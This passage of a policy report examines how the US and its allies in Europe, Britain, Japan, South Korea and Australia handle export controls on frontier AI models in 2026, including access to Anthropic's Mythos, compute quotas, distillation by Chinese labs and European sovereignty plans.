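| | List model weights | Restrict a named foreign company | Reach hosted access | Treat disclosure to foreigners at home as an export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, if member states agree | Only through sanctions | Doubtful; possible for weapons-related advice | No; some help to temporary visitors needs a licence |
| Netherlands | Yes, for public security | EU sanctions, or refusing licences case by case | Same as the EU | Same as the EU |
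| Germany | Yes | EU sanctions, or a temporary order against a transaction | Possible by temporary order; untested | Same as the EU |
| Japan | Yes | Yes, over weapons or military links | Unclear | Partly: non-residents and people under strong foreign influence |
| South Korea | Yes, alongside other countries | Mainly those under UN sanctions | Unclear | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Mainly through sanctions | Doubtful | Yes, with exceptions for 27 countries |

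None of these governments has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. For example, when Japan began requiring licences to ship certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies legally moved production to their Korean subsidiaries. A European developer could similarly train a model at a subsidiary outside the EU and sell the weights from there. Australia's new rule on passing on listed items narrows the gap a little, but only for items that started out in Australia.

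### Wassenaar and the groups that work around it

Russia can veto any addition to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of civilian items with military uses, and has blocked updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even before that, members generally changed the list only once a year, and adding an entry could take up to three years. An entry for frontier models could therefore describe systems several generations old by the time it took effect.

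Wassenaar would be a bad fit even if Russia were not a member. Its founding document provides that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states", while the American controls are aimed at China. The arrangement produces lists of items and has no equivalent of the Entity List that members could apply to a Chinese lab's shell companies.

Like-minded governments have therefore agreed controls among themselves and put them into national law, an approach sometimes called "Wassenaar minus one". Japan and the Netherlands did this for chipmaking equipment. France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden also adopted national lists, and the EU's 500-series has since combined some of those controls. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, for countries that had adopted matching controls on items such as quantum computers. BIS publishes the countries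 that qualify for each item, so a government can see which controls it must adopt to qualify.

Relying on national lists is faster but less uniform. Hogan Lovells notes that Europe's national lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. These differences would be a bigger problem for model weights than for etching machines, because a company could move the weights to the country with the loosest wording in an afternoon. National lists also copy Wassenaar's focus on items, so they contain no ready text on what a cloud company must know about its customers.

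SIPRI suggests adding entries to the Wassenaar or EU control lists for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. It also wants governments to publish guidance on when existing entries cover a model. It warns against listing everything with a wide range of uses, because that would seriously disrupt AI development and ordinary trade.

### Kim's proposal for compute quotas

Even close allies can disagree about what counts as a transfer. In *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, a 2026 paper for the Korea Economic Institute of America, ChangHee Kim considers a South Korean engineer who logs in to a data centre in the United States. This will be a common case, because Korean companies are investing heavily in such centres.

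American controls depend on whether the engineer has seen controlled technology or received the means to see it, such as a password or decryption key. Running a program on the American chips may reveal none. Korean controls depend on whether someone has actively provided technology, for example by sending files, training staff or giving guidance, and it is disputable whether the engineer provides Korean strategic technology by calling functions on the American system. Neither country's rules have a category for access itself. Because their tests differ, one login can require a licence in one country and not the other, and the company may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

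Kim points out that privacy law in the EU and South Korea already treats it as a cross-border transfer when someone abroad can view personal data, even if the data never leave the server. This is a useful precedent, but it doesn't settle whether remote access to a model is an export, because viewing a customer record gives someone the information in it, while prompting a model doesn't give them the model.

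Kim proposes a "compute quota", with which governments would control how much computing power a user consumes over time. In one example, two organisations each have 100 H100 chips. One runs them for two days, or 4,800 chip-hours, and the other runs them almost every day for six months, or roughly 400,000 chip-hours. Rules that count chips treat the two alike, though only the second has used enough computing power to train a serious model.

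Under the proposal, allies would get higher quotas than other countries. Data centres would record each account's nationality, employer and purpose, and software would cut off any account that went over its limit. The two governments would begin with a joint working group on common record-keeping standards, then test quotas in a few sensitive areas, such as military models and critical infrastructure.

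A quota per user would stop a Chinese lab from evading the November rule by renting computing power from several unrelated operators, but only if the operators pooled their records. Operators in several countries would need their governments' permission to do so. Quotas would do much less to prevent distillation, because much of the computing takes place on the American side. Kim accepts that computing power is a poor measure of risk when a project is limited by a lack of data or skilled people.

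### Missing powers, missing will and missing staff

The controls on chipmaking equipment are good evidence that a lack of legal power did not hold allies back. Japan and the Netherlands acted in 2023 under existing statutes, but took four and six months, respectively, to move from announcement to enforcement. Chinese buyers used the delay to stock up, and China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A similar delay before a model-access control took effect would give a developer months to collect a frontier model's answers and train its own model on them.

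In March 2024, American officials asked Germany to restrict exports of the optical parts that Carl Zeiss makes for advanced chipmaking. Germany had the power to do so but was reluctant. That July, it added several other chipmaking tools to its export-control list on its own authority. In August 2024, South Korea gave itself the power to join smaller groups of countries in controlling exports, but by March 2025 it had not used that power to control chip technology.

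Even allies that want to act lack some of the legal powers they would need. Ministers in the Netherlands and South Korea cannot put a Chinese lab on a restricted list for distilling American models, and no ally can safely assume that its export law covers hosted access. Governments could solve the second problem without deciding whether hosted access is an export. They could require cloud companies and resellers to identify their customers as an ordinary condition of doing business. Most would need new legislation, but the requirement would cover a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Frankfurt, which export law does not.

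The shortage of staff is the least visible. Customs officers can open a crate, but model weights leave over a network, and SIPRI notes that authorities have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters. The EU cannot make up for a weak national office, since it does not process licence applications or prosecute anyone. Its members authorised €77.6 billion of exports under these rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). Listing model weights would add to the same officials' work, and an overwhelmed government could approve every application and still comply with the EU rules.

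## Europe between open access and joint controls

European governments could add model weights to their export-control lists under existing laws, but in 2026 they have focused on getting access to American models and funding European ones.

*EÚ nechce prehrať preteky v umelej inteligencii* (24hod.sk, 2026) reports the view of James Green, an analyst at the Centre for European Reform, that the EU has to support its own innovation while also securing access to the most powerful technology and limiting the harm through regulation and international cooperation. His list does not include joint controls with Washington. President Macron probably came closest to proposing them in June, when he announced a platform to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes.

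The member states want different things. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* treats the dispute as a sign of Europe's fragmentation. Germany joined both individually and through the EU. The two governments agree that Europe needs more technology of its own. In November 2025 they hosted a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin and set up a task force to define the term, according to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025).

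### The negotiations over Mythos

When Anthropic previewed Mythos in early April 2026, it gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google. Outside the United States, only Britain's AI Security Institute was on the first list, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). The European Commission negotiated with Anthropic for several weeks and met its executives in San Francisco in late May. On 1 June the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

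The two sides still had to settle the terms. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. A hosted model can only look for flaws in code that the user sends to it, so an agency that uses one to check its own software reveals that software to the provider.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic eleven days later. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the EU had already negotiated an agreement by then, but the Commission had spoken only of possible future access. ENISA therefore seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was using.

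The Commission first responded that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", as quoted by the state-owned China Daily (2026). Three days later, at the G7 summit in Evian, Ursula von der Leyen was more conciliatory. She praised American steps to make developers release powerful models responsibly and compared them to testing planes before flying them, according to Mediafax's *Este în interesul UE și al SUA*. She told the leaders that the United States and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI" (Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). The Commission accepted government checks on new models but objected to checks that shut out Europeans.

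After Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew the order, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic and was meanwhile using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which aims to improve Europe's own testing and create regular channels for secure access to advanced models.

ENISA finally received Mythos 5 in September. The agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

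The June order explains only part of the delay, because it was in force for just 18 of the 101 days between the Commission's confirmation of the offer and the report that ENISA had the model. Bloomberg attributes much of the rest to disputes over the type and scope of ENISA's access, although it also says that foreign institutions remained uncertain about their access after Washington eased the restrictions. No public account mentions any European promise to control exports or check cloud customers in return for access.

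The EU has thus obtained the right for one agency to test some leading models. Regnier said in September that it had access to most of the newest ones, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* (2026). That helps ENISA warn others about what the models can do, but it does not let a power company in Lyon run Mythos on its own software.

### The planned US-EU technology dialogue

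The Commission first said on 1 April that it was in talks with Washington about a digital dialogue, as Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation* reported. At that stage, the White House would not lower its 50 per cent tariffs on European steel and aluminium until Brussels eased its rules on online content and on the market power of large platforms.

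Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, answered at the end of April, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk". *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026) also reports his view that Washington did not want a "formal structure" and preferred direct talks on particular issues. Washington had little interest in reviving the Trade and Technology Council, the forum the Biden administration had set up with the EU.

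By 1 July the dialogue's expected agenda had grown to include frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity, according to Axios. An EU delegation was in the United States to work out the scope of the talks, how often the two sides would meet and at what level. Regnier repeated that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

The Commission's position protects existing laws, above all the AI Act, which sets safety duties for AI developers and users. Regnier said in September that compliance was an obligation and that the Commission had sent its first requests for information. The EU can still amend the act, and has already delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission's position also leaves the EU free to add new rules, such as requiring cloud companies and resellers to identify their customers.

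It is less clear who could promise Washington such a duty. The Commission conducts the dialogue, but member states handle export licensing, and a new EU law would need their approval and that of the European Parliament. The Commission could offer to propose a law but could not guarantee the result. If Washington avoids formal structures, Europe might never get a written promise of access in return for its own commitments.

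The German Marshall Fund's article proposes a working group on frontier AI to settle disagreements over export controls before they grow into another dispute. The group would build on a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity standards that both sides have already committed to pursue.

### Reasons to align with Washington

Cyber defence is the most pressing reason. The German Marshall Fund's article calls models that find software flaws quickly a "game-changer" for defenders, if access is reliable. The threat seems to be growing in Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the country had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

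Early access also lets governments prepare. When Regnier confirmed Anthropic's offer in June, he said it would help give a clear picture of the risks and that a new wave of powerful models was coming. An agency that gets each model three months late will spend much of its time studying outdated risks while attackers use newer tools.

Europe shares American concern about China, but unevenly. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, published in April, notes that Europe and the United States have worked closely on export controls against Russia and argues that Europe should show Washington the value of doing the same on AI and China. It also acknowledges that the EU has no unified position on China. Šefčovič can point to Chinese overcapacity in steel as a common problem, but a government that wants tariffs on Chinese steel may not want to police Chinese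 companies' use of American AI.

American officials also make a commercial case. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, who launched Pax Silica, calling digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity". The administration wants allies to buy complete packages of American AI instead, through an export programme. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes the programme as a possible pillar of the administration's AI diplomacy.

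The Atlantic Council's main worry about alignment is that American policy is unpredictable. European leaders fear that any part of it could change in a deal between Washington and Beijing, as happened when the Affiliates Rule was suspended.

Those doubts came up again in November, when Washington asked its partners to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco declaration on 15 November without the EU. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* cites a report in La Repubblica that the EU, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to join within days.

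The declaration is not binding. It identifies a wide range of sensitive assets, from chips to expertise, and sets up working groups on supply chains, security and AI adoption. Key4biz warns that European governments could end up coordinating restrictions without equivalent guarantees of access to technology. This is a fair criticism of the sequence, because members would agree to protect the technology before learning what they may use.

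### Reasons for independence

At a meeting of European leaders and technology companies in Paris on 2 December, von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, so Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, compared this dependence with Europe's old reliance on foreign fossil fuels and raw materials and said Europe should not repeat the mistake.

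Others want to protect a market for European companies. Aura Salla, the member of the European Parliament who wants Europe to build its own frontier AI, would also reserve European data and the European market mainly for European technology. European cloud providers hold 15 per cent of their home market, against 70 per cent for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to 2025 figures from Synergy Research Group cited by WITA, a Washington trade association. But a hospital that had to buy a weaker European model would bear some of the burden of building up its supplier.

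Europe's ability to enforce the AI Act also depends on having alternatives to foreign models and clouds. Brookings analysts warn that a country reliant on them may remain formally sovereign but lose practical control of important infrastructure. A regulator will find it easier to fine a developer, or order a model off the market, if its country's banks and hospitals could manage without that developer.

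Most governments are combining approaches. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could, and "build around what we can't". The German Marshall Fund's article similarly describes full technological sovereignty as unachievable, and predicts that Europe will move national-security data to its own systems while companies keep using American ones.

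### European models, computing and public contracts

Europe, including Britain, produced two advanced AI models in 2025, compared with 59 in the United States and 35 in China. RTVE's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) takes these figures from Stanford University's annual report and adds that Europe has 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity.

European leaders' hopes rest mainly on Mistral, a French developer. Macron calls it one of the few companies outside the United States and China that can build frontier models. Investors value it at €21 billion, and it expects at least €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November that Europe had the technology and talent it needed but lacked speed, funding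 and coordination. The European Commission has also launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for large European models, according to its *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration*.

The Dublin meeting was the leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI. Von der Leyen said Europe needs to invest €500 billion or more for technological sovereignty, including in chip factories and computing as well as models. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* and Report's *Costa* (2026) give the total. Further projects came out of the Paris meeting, with eight large companies taking part, including Mistral, ASML, Siemens and Airbus (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026).

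| Plan | Size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI factories (supercomputing for researchers and start-ups) | 19 sites | Open |
| AI gigafactories (larger computing centres) | 7 sites, about €30 billion | In preparation |
| Joint projects of the eight companies, including Mistral and ASML's computing capacity | No budget yet | No timetable yet |
| About 30 projects from 80 other companies | More than €3 billion | Presented in Paris |
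| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (EU investment in technology companies) | Not announced | Commission still designing it |

The gigafactory money is about 6 per cent of von der Leyen's €500 billion. Much of the rest would depend on private investors and on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. EU leaders failed to reach agreement on that budget on 26 November. Under a proposal from António Costa, the president of the European Council, competitiveness funding would rise by 120 per cent (Prompt Media, *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034*, 2026). Costa also proposed a 3 per cent levy on the net turnover of certain digital companies. American companies would probably pay much of it, so this way of financing European independence could start another dispute with Washington.

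Public purchasing could help European developers sooner. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that Macron wants European companies to receive "their first big contracts". The officials who prepared the Dublin meeting asked leaders how public-sector demand could support a European AI market, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Some governments have already acted on their own. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with the French firm ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also changed supplier.

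In Paris, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, argued that Europe should stop lamenting that it has fallen behind and focus on using AI in industry. BMW, Mistral and Siemens, for instance, plan models for designing and testing vehicles. Europe's engineering data may well give it an advantage there. But a model that simulates car crashes cannot replace Mythos for finding flaws in a bank's software, so success in industrial AI would leave Europe's cyber defenders as dependent as before.

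### Chinese models on European servers

A European company can also avoid American control by running a Chinese open-weight model on a European server, which keeps the company's data in Europe.

Some companies that market themselves as sovereign European alternatives already offer Chinese models. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, reports that Mistral offers GLM, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, and that Chinese models run on French government computers. He put politically sensitive questions to models from European providers and collected more than 4,400 answers. By his own classification, GLM responded with propaganda or a refusal 64 per cent of the time in Chinese and 47 per cent in English. Hosting a model in Europe removes the risk of being cut off from it, but does not remove what the developer trained into it.

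Mistral's own models have a smaller version of the problem. Mistral Medium denied that camps existed in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but never in French or English.

These offerings complicate any agreement with Washington on distillation. American agencies accuse several labs of it, including Zhipu, the maker of GLM. If Washington asked allies to act against distilled models as well as the people who make them, France would face pressure to stop its leading AI company from offering GLM. GPPi notes that officials in Washington have recently debated limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. European customers who chose such models because nobody could withdraw them would be the least willing to accept similar limits.

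### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. It relies more on its skill at testing models and its relationship with Washington. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute. The same month, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to defend critical infrastructure with AI, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*.

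Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
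- AI serves the public good, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is due to publish draft technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

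The compact would mainly govern how companies build and test AI. Only the phrase about bad actors touches on who may use a model. The G20 could hardly agree on controls aimed at China, because China is a member. In September Burnham had said that common standards should secure the access Britain needs to prepare for AI's risks, but the four principles mention access only for independent checks.

President Trump is also an obstacle. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and the EU faces the same opposition to the international safety agreement it wants. Virkkunen said at the end of that month that the Commission would keep seeking one, and the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international AI safety body (Mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության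 կանոնների վրա* (2026)). Britain is making its case in a forum where the United States has a seat and a veto. The Finnish and Norwegian plan could go ahead without American agreement, but it would then have no power over the companies that build most frontier models.

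## The choices of Japan, South Korea and Australia

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic announced it was opening Mythos to about 150 more organisations, including Japanese banks, South Korean chipmakers and Australian security agencies. Ten days later the Commerce Department's order shut them out. All three countries have defence treaties with the United States and were founding members of Pax Silica. Unlike EU members, each also has a single government that can respond to Washington and writes its own export-control law. If Washington can't agree joint controls on model access with these three, it is unlikely to do so with countries with weaker ties.

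### Japan's banks and its industrial strategy

Japan obtained Mythos with help from the US Treasury. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent visited in May and, according to Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, promised the government and financial institutions access within two weeks. The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI* reports that the three largest banks expected to be included. On 22 May, while they waited, the financial regulator urged institutions to prepare for AI-assisted attacks and to suspend their own systems if necessary.

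When Japan received access, Katayama said the country was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). The reports mention no Japanese promise in return, but they show an American cabinet member arranging access to a private company's model a month before the Commerce Department claimed the power to withhold it.

Japanese financial firms also rely on American models in other ways. Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* reports that major banks had received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber by late May. Daiwa Securities and Sumitomo Life are among the members of a joint project on AI in everyday financial services, according to Telecompaper's *NEC, Anthropic and eight financial institutions launch AI collaboration initiative*.

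Taira Masaaki, a former Japanese cybersecurity minister, argues in Takenaka's interview *Japan Shifts to Proactive Cyberdefense* (2026) that oil-importing countries would be fine for a few months if a blockade closed the Strait of Hormuz, but that access to Fable 5 stops the moment Washington orders it. Taira was deputy chair of the team that wrote the governing Liberal Democratic Party's AI white paper in May, which advised against trying to build an entirely Japanese AI system.

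Taira thinks Japanese companies have almost no chance of competing directly with a general model such as Google's Gemini. The party would rather put public and private money into models that control robots, drones and vehicles, and into specialised models for fields such as medicine. Taira makes an exception for defence and intelligence. He says Japan has to use Palantir's software because it plans joint operations with American forces, but he wants a Japanese equivalent alongside it. He thinks other countries would buy a Japanese system that kept their data secure, even if it were a little less advanced.

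This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but like Europe's bet on industrial AI, it would leave the country's cyber defenders needing American models.

### Fugu and Ren Ito's argument

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that investors valued at nearly $3 billion in November 2025, sells a different kind of protection. In late June, with the order still in force, it launched Fugu, which draws on several companies' models and switches to another provider if one cuts off access. Customers send every request to one address, where Fugu, itself a small language model, either answers it or divides it among other models, then checks and combines their results. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, the stronger version matches Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on standard tests, though the company relied on the rival developers' own figures for their models.

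Sakana advertises Fugu as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The claim is fair for an order like the one in June, which hit a single developer. But Sakana says it will later add open-weight models and more of its own to the pool of models Fugu draws on, which suggests that the pool at launch consisted mainly of other companies' closed models. If Washington restricted all the leading American models at once, Fugu could use only the models that were left. *Sovereign AI After Fugu*, from the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, welcomes the ability to switch models but accepts that export controls can still do damage.

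Fugu also makes Sakana an intermediary, much like the aggregator OpenRouter. If Washington asked Tokyo to make intermediaries identify their customers, the requirement would cover Sakana, even though it is Japan's hedge against American controls. Sakana would have good reason to comply, because it needs the American models.

Ren Ito, Sakana's chairman and co-founder and a former diplomat, was among the business leaders invited to the G7 summit at Evian. Ito (2026), in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, argues that governments should worry less about which model is best than about which they can be sure of using. He opposes building a national champion because leads in AI vanish within months and even tens of billions of dollars may not be enough to compete with the largest technology companies. He recommends that a country keep several suppliers and be able to switch between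 them, so that nobody gains much by cutting off one. He also thinks it needs its own experts, for instance in an AI safety institute, to judge which models are useful and which are risky.

Ito writes that for America's closest allies "the first priority should be to preserve access", and that allies with resilient technology make the United States stronger. The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026) reports this as an appeal to Washington, but the essay is at least as much advice to the allies. Ito does not argue for joint controls. Ito wants access that "is not conditioned on political alignment", and a scheme that rewarded allies for policing American models would set that kind of condition.

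Ito sells the sort of product he recommends, and he doesn't discuss what happens if Washington restricts several American developers together. The only other country with a group of frontier developers is China. But he is probably right about bargaining power, because the more easily Japanese companies can switch models, the less Japan would have to concede for any one of them. He does not expect a break with American suppliers. According to The Next Web, he told TechCrunch that "US models remain important to Asia".

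### Tokyo's requests and its exposure to China

The Japanese government has since sought wider use of advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and planned to ask for early warning of software flaws before they are published, according to CNA's *Japan to seek software vulnerability data from US AI firms*, which cites the Nikkei newspaper. In October hackers attempted millions of attacks on websites that use PHP, a programming language that runs much of the internet, after critical flaws in it became public. On 6 November the government announced an emergency package that included AI and cyber rescue teams, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026).

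Washington might find it easier to give allies early warning of software flaws than access to the models that find them. A developer could tell Japan about a flaw in a railway's control software without letting anyone there use the model. But a list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous in itself, so the developer would want to know who in Japan would hold it.

Japan has also improved its ability to trace hostile activity. A May 2025 law lets the police or the Self-Defense Forces disable servers anywhere in the world that threaten critical infrastructure. Taira explains that officials may analyse machine-generated data and compare it with information from partner countries, but may not read the content of messages. Because the law is about attacks, it probably wouldn't let them trace the accounts, apparently in Japan, that Moonshot used to collect Claude's answers.

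Allies that join American controls risk damaging their relations and trade with China. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026), a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes that Japan's 2023 restrictions on chipmaking tools caused controversy in Tokyo, where some policymakers and industry leaders feared provoking Beijing and hurting firms with many Chinese customers. He argues that Washington must offset such harm if it wants cooperation to last, and that reported disagreements within the Trump administration over selling Nvidia chips to China have made American policy less credible.

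Checks on who uses American models would cost Japan's toolmakers nothing directly, but Beijing could retaliate elsewhere. In January 2026, during a quarrel over Taiwan, it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces. A broader ban on rare earths would hurt the robot and drone makers on which Taira's strategy depends.

### South Korea and the SK Telecom dispute

A South Korean company was part of the background to the June order. Dong-Ilbo's *美, 앤스로픽 AI 외국인 차단뒤엔…中연계 의심 韓통신사* (2026) summarises an account that the Washington Post published on 15 June, citing two White House officials:

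1. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that were to have early use of Mythos 5, and officials approved it.
2. Anthropic then gave access to 50 more without approval, and did not immediately hand over their names.
3. When the second list arrived, officials found on it a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links with China.
4. Anthropic revoked the company's access.

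WIRED then identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier (James, 2026, *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*). WIRED's account differs slightly from the Post's in saying that the White House ordered the revocation.

The carrier's own ties to China look slight. James's article, which SoylentNews reproduces, puts the carrier's 2024 revenue in China at about $1.9 million and its staff there at seven. The suspicion seems to stem from the carrier's parent, SK Group, whose companies have large interests in Chinese chips and energy. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* adds that the group held a stake in China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, until 2009.

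SK Telecom denies any link with China and told Dong-A that it uses no Chinese equipment. But Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각* reports that all three South Korean carriers are thought to have Huawei equipment in their fixed-line networks. SK Telecom may have meant only its mobile network. The American officials spoke anonymously and gave no public evidence for the company to respond to.

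It is also unclear how much the episode contributed to the order. The Post reported that the episode seriously damaged officials' trust in Anthropic's ability to protect sensitive technology. But those officials had been considering export controls for weeks, and Amazon's report on Fable 5's safeguards, which came later, raised a different problem.

Neither Anthropic's ownership test nor BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule seems to explain the decision, since no report says that Chinese companies or companies on US restricted-party lists own half or more of SK Telecom. The White House was applying a looser standard of suspected links with China, which it has not defined and which could cover much of South Korean industry. SK Hynix belongs to the same group and was in the same round of new Mythos users, but the reports name only SK Telecom as losing access.

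Anthropic chose SK Telecom and the White House rejected it. None of these accounts describes the South Korean government taking part in either decision. If Korean officials had nominated the users, Washington could have raised its doubts with them, and they could have vouched for the company or quietly withdrawn its nomination.

### South Korea's chips, models and Chinese factories

On 17 June, even though the models were still offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum of understanding with the science ministry, naming SK Telecom among its local partners. Samsung and SK Hynix have both invested in Anthropic, and they make much of the memory that AI models run on, so South Korea and American developers depend on each other.

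South Korea has gone further than Japan towards building its own general model. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, LG, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to build national models. The company that worried the White House was also helping to build South Korea's alternative to American AI.

The government is supporting this work with computing power. Kim notes that in March 2026 it began to distribute the first part of a national pool of 10,000 graphics processors. If all of them were Nvidia H100s and worked on one model at full speed, they would need about four months to perform the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights:

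10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^7 seconds, or 117 days

No single team will have that much, because the government is dividing the pool, and real training runs fall well short of full speed. The pool also relies on foreign chips, whose export Washington can restrict. Kim reports that in March the Commerce Department drafted rules that would require licences for nearly all AI chip exports worldwide. For shipments of more than 200,000 chips, the draft would require the buyer's country to agree to build data centres in the United States.

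South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets risk-management duties for high-performance systems, with enforcement in phases from 2027. It does not settle who may use a model, and South Korea would have to add any duty to check customers. The Joint Fact Sheet that the United States and South Korea published in November 2025 does not settle this either, since it is mainly about trade, investment and defence. Kim's paper, part of a collection on carrying the fact sheet forward, presents access to AI computing as an issue the allies still have to work out.

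Of the three countries, South Korea has the most to lose in China. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi, and China has punished South Korean firms before. In 2017, after South Korea accepted an American missile-defence system, Chinese authorities closed dozens of shops belonging to Lotte, which had provided land for the system, and restricted group tours to South Korea.

Washington has applied pressure as well. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, LG Uplus, another carrier, faced American demands around 2019 because it used Huawei's mobile equipment. A law that required cloud companies and resellers to identify all their customers, and did not mention China, would probably provoke Beijing less than refusing to sell it memory chips, which South Korean companies already have to do when BIS tells them to.

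### Australia after the cut-off

Anthropic briefed Australian agencies on Mythos in the spring but did not let them use it. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, welcomed the June expansion of access, which covered the government and private companies.

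*The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, 2026) points out that when the order came, researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia also lost the models, with no warning and no backup plan. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models* notes that the order exempted none of its members.

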